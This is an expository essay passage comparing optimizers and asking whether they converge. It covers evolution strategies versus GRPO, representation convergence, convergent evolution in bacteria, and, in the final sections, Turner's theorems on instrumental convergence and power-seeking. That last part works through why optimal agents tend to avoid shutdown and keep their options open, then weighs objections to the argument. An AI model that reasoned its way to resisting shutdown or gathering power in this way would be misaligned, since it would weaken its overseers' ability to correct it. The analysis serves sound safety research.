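In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller models. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. On all seven models they tried, evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, a standard method that uses gradients to make a model's better answers more likely.

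*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two of the same models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight pairings of model and task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model, and evolution strategies again did better, on all four tasks, when they ran for 300 steps. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved.

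| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6 | 74.5 |

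With the same Qwen model and puzzle, GRPO scored 14.8% in one study and 56.4% in another. That difference is larger than any gap between the two methods in the table, so implementation and settings matter more here than the choice between evolution and gradients.

Evolution strategies have a clearer weakness in what the model forgets. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%. Their theory attributes this to noise. With d weights and T steps, random noise alone moves the weights by a distance of about

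α · √(dT/N).

For α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the predicted distance is 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Nearly all the movement is therefore noise unrelated to the task, but it can damage other abilities.

Thirty random directions are enough for fine-tuning in a space with 4 billion dimensions. To explain this, Hoy and colleagues cite work showing that the fine-tuning loss curves noticeably in only a small number of directions, so noise in the others does little harm to the task. Here too, the optimizer benefits from a particular structure. The evidence comes from models that gradient descent has already trained, so it doesn't show that evolution could replace gradient descent from the start.

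The two methods are also closely related. The average update of an evolution strategy points along the gradient of the score, smoothed over nearby weights. In effect, an evolution strategy estimates a gradient by noisy trial and error, so its success is weak evidence that a fundamentally different method works equally well.

### The hardware lottery

Transformers may also have spread because they suit the available hardware and software. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win for this reason even if it is no better than its rivals, and called this the hardware lottery. One of the essay's examples is neural networks, which became practical only when researchers began to run them on graphics chips made for video games.

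Transformers spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, which these chips do very fast. Decision trees consist of many small branching steps, which suit the chips less well. The success of transformers attracts investment in chips and software that suit them better, and every new transformer benefits. TabPFN-3, for instance, can use an existing attention routine written for one generation of Nvidia chips, which makes it 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on a million rows. AlphaEvolve adds to this advantage by speeding up the matrix multiplication used to train Gemini.

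Evolution strategies show how much a method's fit with hardware matters. Adding independent noise to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 million random numbers for each copy of the matrix. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) instead creates the noise by multiplying two thin matrices, which need only 8,192 random numbers in the simplest case and let a graphics chip evaluate many copies together. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this raises the variance of the gradient estimate by only about 0.1% for a matrix of that size. The change made it efficient to train models with billions of parameters, while the problems and the basic idea of the search stayed the same.

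The no-free-lunch theorems count evaluations or examples and ignore running time, so how well a method suits its problems can be separated from how well it suits the hardware. If transformers win only because they run faster, their lead should disappear when every method gets the same data and as much time as it can use. The lead of TabPFN, a transformer, on small tables is partial evidence that speed is not the only reason, since boosted trees received the same rows and hours of tuning. But TabPFN had also trained on trillions of tokens of artificial data, which would hardly have been practical without fast chips.

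Ivan changed the structure of the data instead of the hardware by shuffling the pixels of photographs, and convolutional networks lost their lead. Shuffling did not change the amount of computation, so the lead must have come from a match between the networks and the original images.

The most direct test would change the hardware and keep the problems fixed. Researchers would train transformers and a rival architecture on the same data, using chips designed for the rival and tuning both with equal effort. Hardware would be the better explanation for the success of transformers if the ranking reversed, and the structure of the problems would be if transformers still performed better. Such a test would be very expensive for large language models, and until someone runs it, the popularity of transformers is only weak evidence that they are better suited to real problems.

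## Whether different optimizers arrive at the same solutions

Two optimizers that suit a problem equally well can still find different solutions. But some people have claimed that successful optimizers find the same ones. Some machine learning researchers claim this about what neural networks represent, some biologists about the forms of living things, and some writers on AI about the goals of intelligent agents.

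Different optimizers would need more than structured problems to arrive at the same solutions. Networks would also have to share data, tasks or an inductive bias. Organisms would have to share an environment or a genetic starting point, and agents would need a world in which the same means are useful for many goals.

### Comparing two networks

Comparing the weights of two networks reveals little. If we swap two hidden units together with their connections, the weights change but the function stays the same, so even one layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements. Researchers therefore compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network's units produce in response to each input. Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare the lists entry by entry, but they can check whether inputs that produce similar lists in one network also do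 so in the other.

One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the k inputs most similar to a given input in each network and calculates what share of them the two networks have in common. The score is the average over all inputs. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Let K and L be the tables of these similarities in the two networks, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

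CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which works like a correlation and equals 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model this way. They give photographs to the vision model and their captions to the language model, then check whether photographs with similar representations have captions with similar representations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

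Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and large models learn to represent the world that produced them.

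Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more test tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. To measure this agreement, they used 1,024 captioned pictures and checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Even the highest-scoring pairs shared only about 1.6 of the ten on average, a score of 0.16 out of 1, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

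They suggest three causes:

- **Tasks.** Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to solve many tasks has fewer to choose from.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it and to find it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks prefer simple ways of fitting the data, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

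Each cause of convergence depends on something that the models share. Training on more tasks narrows models to the same set of suitable representations only if their tasks are similar, and even a small set can contain very different representations. Greater capacity makes models more alike only if their training objectives have similar optima. A shared simplicity bias could make networks agree even where they are wrong about the world. ReLU networks, for example, seem to favour smooth functions even on tasks where those functions work badly.

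Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, for an idealized world made up of separate events. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. At the optimum of a common training method, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each makes up 1% of observations and they form 0.1% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 10. A camera and a written record that each give every event its own distinct label would preserve this ratio, so an image model and a text model would learn the same similarities.

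The argument is sound, but it assumes that both kinds of data contain the same information. A caption usually omits most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues themselves point out that a photograph can't fully convey a belief in free speech. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists similar convergence proofs for several kinds of training. These proofs also need suitable assumptions about how the data arise, and they apply at the global optimum, which real training may not reach.

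### Correcting for chance

Large networks can look alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of units even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. If all units vary independently, two unrelated networks with d units each, compared on n inputs, score about

d / (n + d).

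With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the chance score is 0.5, and with 4,096 units it is 0.8. The units of real networks are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but wide models still score higher by chance. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores can be well above the average.

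Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong caption. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, and count only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled pairs produce.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original setup. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore increasingly place the same inputs close together, but there is little evidence that they share an overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

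*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds a stricter test, which counts shared neighbours fully only if the models also agree on how similar those neighbours are. The models kept about 84% of their agreement under a loose version of this requirement, and less as it became stricter.

### Larger collections of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is far above chance, but two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

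The models differ on details. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest match for a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions increased agreement, up to about 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement on the full ordering of distances was only 51% to 58% as high as between two vision models.

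They also tested 55 language models, including newer ones. Agreement with vision models levelled off when they ranked the language models by reasoning and knowledge tests, but the original trend partly continued when they used simpler language tests. They kept the vision models fixed, so agreement might still increase if both kinds of model improved together.

Coarse agreement can still be useful. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched image models with language models without using any captioned pictures. The method divides each model's representations into 30 clusters, finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them, and refines the match. On average, about 15% of the other candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was, compared with 50% for random matching. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million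 captioned images, the figure is 0.06%.

This is strong evidence that image and text models represent the world in broadly similar ways, because the method used no information about which pictures went with which words. The large gap between the method's results and CLIP's is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding that the similarity does not extend to details.

### Shared data, architecture and history

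Even when models really are similar, the cause may be a shared design rather than a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were. Transformers start out alike because they share a design, and training makes them less alike. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that predict the next token resembled one another more than any of them resembled a fourth model with a different design. Design predicted similarity better than developer or data source did. However, the comparison covers only four models, and the pattern appeared when similarity was measured with CKA but not with nearest neighbours.

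Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. If cows always stand on grass in the training photographs, two networks can agree perfectly while both represent something closer to "cow or grass" than "cow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot show which of these a network represents, so they cannot establish that models have converged on reality.

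Networks trained in nearly the same way can still differ. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Then both trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

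After 50,000 further steps, the networks' accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average. But their average CKA in two chosen layers was about 0.81 and had not moved closer to 1 since step 10,000. The networks gave different answers on 2.9% of images, although each was wrong on only about 1.6%, which suggests that they mostly made different mistakes. This last comparison covers just five pairs of networks on an easy task, but it rules out design, starting weights and final training data as the cause of the differences between them.

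### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a much sharper contrast between networks that produce the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's response as a picture.

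One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated their networks to produce the next 15. Visitors had no fixed target, so if a picture of an egg mutated into something like a teapot, a visitor could decide to breed teapots. One lineage led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then took a network of the same design with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

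The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate, and the trained network's a fractured entangled representation.

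In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the skull in ways that have no clear meaning. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they also published the results for all the weights. The trained network still looked disordered when they combined its units in a different way to check for hidden order.

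### What such a small experiment can establish

The skull is a counterexample to the claim that networks with the same behavior must have the same internals. The two networks that produce it are small, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. They give practically the same output for every pixel, so they are stronger evidence than two networks with similar test scores.

However, it provides little evidence of how often this happens in large models. Huh and colleagues expect convergence in models that have to solve many tasks, while each of these networks draws one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on pictures of many skulls to see whether it learns their symmetry. They also point to uneven behavior in language models, such as GPT-3 adding pencils correctly but not chickens. That is weaker evidence, since a model can make such errors for many reasons, and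 GPT-4 no longer made this one.

The experiment also does not show that evolution produces better internal structure than gradient descent. The ancestors of the skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on the symmetry. The people who selected the pictures may also have preferred regular ones. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that the path of the search mattered more than the use of evolution.

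Gradient descent can also find more regular internal representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the first network's activity, and penalized the first when its activity compressed badly. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with this method solved new problems after about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

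The internal differences can affect later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, for instance to open and then close the skull's mouth. After 30 rounds, the rest of the skull was largely intact in the evolved network but had degraded in the one that came from gradient descent.

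Most of these changes came from adjusting a weight in the evolved network, which may have given that network an advantage. It also did better on two changes suggested by an image-editing program, though not all such changes worked equally well. Both kinds of network forgot a lot when they were trained to add an arbitrary X to one side of the skull. The evolved network's internal structure therefore helps only with changes that suit it, much as an inductive bias helps only with problems it matches.

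### Repeated evolution

Evolution has often produced similar solutions in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. Their shared physical environment explains much of the resemblance, because optics allows only a few ways to form a sharp image. But vertebrate eyes have a blind spot, where nerve fibres that run in front of the light-sensitive cells leave through a gap in the retina, while octopus eyes have none because the fibres run behind these cells.

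Evolution can also reach nearly the same molecule from different starting points. Arctic cod and a group of Antarctic fishes both make antifreeze proteins that consist mainly of the same three amino acids repeated many times. The Antarctic gene developed from the gene for a digestive enzyme, while the Arctic one came from DNA that had not coded for a protein.

In other cases, populations evolved the same solution partly because they started with the same genetic variants. Sticklebacks from the sea have colonized many lakes and repeatedly lost most of their bony plates there. They usually did so through the same variant of a gene called *Eda*, which is already present at low frequency in the sea. Both selection for fewer plates in lakes and this shared supply of variants help explain the repetition. Evolution can also repeat itself without a common environment when mutations produce some traits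 more readily than others, as they do with symmetric protein complexes.

Lists of cases of convergent evolution do not show how often evolution repeats itself. For that, we would also need to count the lineages that faced the same problem and solved it differently or not at all. The elephant's trunk, for example, is very useful, but few other animals have anything like it.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

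Experiments can supply the missing count. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria double about 6.6 times before the glucose runs out. The experiment has continued for more than 80,000 generations, and the researchers regularly freeze samples that they can revive later.

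The 12 populations changed in many of the same ways. All of them evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. After 50,000 generations, they grew on average about 1.7 times as fast as their ancestor in direct competition. Mutations also accumulated in the same genes. In populations with a normal mutation rate, about half of the mutations that changed a protein were in roughly 2% of the genes. But the populations usually had different mutations within those genes, so they were more alike in how they worked than in their exact DNA sequences.

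The main exception is the use of citrate. The liquid has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved this ability and grew several times denser, but the other 11 have not. One success in 12 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, so this count alone can't establish whether the change was very unlikely or merely uncommon.

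Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. They reported in 2008 that the ability evolved again 17 times, but only in bacteria descended from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation had apparently made the final step more likely. Later work traced that step to a duplicated stretch of DNA, which placed a citrate transport gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

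The outcome also depends heavily on the environment. The ability evolved in only one of Lenski's 12 populations, but in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* often evolved it within about 12 to 100 generations when they selected for it directly.

In a separate experiment in 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues measured how long past differences last. They took bacteria from the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and let three copies of each evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. The founders had differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, and most of those differences disappeared. Differences in cell size, which mattered less for growth, largely remained. Similarly, the accuracy of Mutlu's networks converged while their internal representations kept traces of the past.

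### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in the 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that if the history of life could run again, it would turn out very differently. His main example was the Burgess Shale, a deposit of roughly 500-million-year-old fossils with many unfamiliar body plans. Gould argued that an observer at the time could not have predicted which of these animals would leave descendants, and that small accidents early on could therefore have prevented vertebrates, including humans, from appearing.

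Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he used hundreds of cases of repeated evolution to argue that life has only a limited number of workable solutions and that evolution repeatedly arrives at them. On this view, something like human intelligence was close to inevitable, though not necessarily in our species.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same outcome. Conway Morris could cite the streamlined shape that sharks and dolphins share as evidence of convergence. But dolphins have lungs where sharks have gills, and Gould could cite that difference as evidence that history affects the outcome.

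In replicate experiments, populations with the same ancestor and environment often evolve in parallel, especially in traits that strongly affect growth, but whether a population evolves a particular innovation can still depend on its history. Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos found in a 2018 review that outcomes often repeat among closely related populations and repeat less reliably when the founders differ more.

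These results are evidence against the strongest versions of both views, but we cannot infer from them whether intelligence was inevitable. Lenski's populations have far more in common than two distant branches of life do, and 80,000 generations of bacteria are a tiny part of evolutionary history. Human-like intelligence has also appeared only once on Earth, as far as we know, so we have no replicates.

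### Goals and open options

Agents with different goals might want some of the same things as means to those goals. Money, for example, is useful for building hospitals and for collecting stamps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that most goals would lead an intelligent machine to preserve itself and acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea. They describe an environment as a set of states, with fixed rules for which actions lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward over time as possible. They then consider every reward function that can be made by shuffling the numbers among the states.

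Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down permanently or stay on and later choose one of three other permanent states. The four states have different rewards, and the agent tries to maximize its long-run reward. The rewards can be assigned to the states in 4! = 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters. With 99 other permanent states instead of three, staying on would be optimal in 99% of the assignments.

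This holds for any starting reward function. If a designer makes shutdown the most rewarding state, most shuffled versions of that reward function still make some other state the most rewarding. The theorem extends the argument to more complicated environments in which one choice can lead to every outcome that another can, plus additional ones.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by the average reward it could obtain across many possible goals. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among three permanent states gets 3/4 on average, while an agent with only one gets 1/2. Keeping options open therefore tends to preserve power in this sense.

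The goals in this theorem have no structure. The set of all shuffled reward functions is closed under permutation, like the sets of functions on which all optimizers perform equally well on average. The regularity comes from the environment, which stays fixed and in which one choice leads to more states than the other. If each choice led to two permanent states, neither would be optimal more often than the other.

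It also matters whether goals assign values to resulting states or to sequences of actions. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions at each of three steps, and its goal assigns a value to each full sequence. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with each action, so shuffling the values among the sequences favours neither first action, even if one of them leads to shutdown.

### From optimal policies to real agents

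An optimal policy makes the best possible choice in every situation, which no trained system does. In an online discussion with Turner, another researcher objected that optimal behavior in anything like the real world would take infinite computation. If we judged humans by reproduction alone, the optimal human would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can infer little from that about how people behave.

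Turner first defended optimal policies as a simplified starting point, like a physicist's frictionless surface, but later accepted the objection and called it a serious error not to have done so earlier. Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with an internal goal, but not for optimal policies for the reward function used in training.

Training a system with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. Gradient descent might produce a system that follows rules or habits and does little planning. Even if the system does plan, its goals depend on its training data and on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

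In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that are not optimal. The main condition is that changing some setting, such as their goal, can redirect them from one outcome to another. But their extension still counts rearrangements of the settings, and a training process with a strong inductive bias may make some of these far more likely than others.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader argument by assuming that an agent's basic desires are random and working out which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. Such an agent would tend to keep its future choices open, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. It would also tend to leave less to chance and preserve its current desires, but it would have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Gallow concludes that these tendencies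 support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

Counting options can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose the 99 alternatives to shutdown differ only in details the agent doesn't care about, so they all have the same reward. If that reward is equally likely to be higher or lower than the reward for shutdown, staying on is optimal half the time, not 99%. The result depends on how we divide the world into states and on which goals we consider equally likely.

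The objection to averaging uniformly over problems also applies to averaging uniformly over goals. People choose what to train a system for, and training favours some goals over others, so the goals of real systems are not random. Power-seeking could therefore be less or more common than the theorem suggests. A system trained only to finish small tasks and then stop might have little use for keeping its options open, while one trained to make as much money as possible would have a direct reason to acquire resources.
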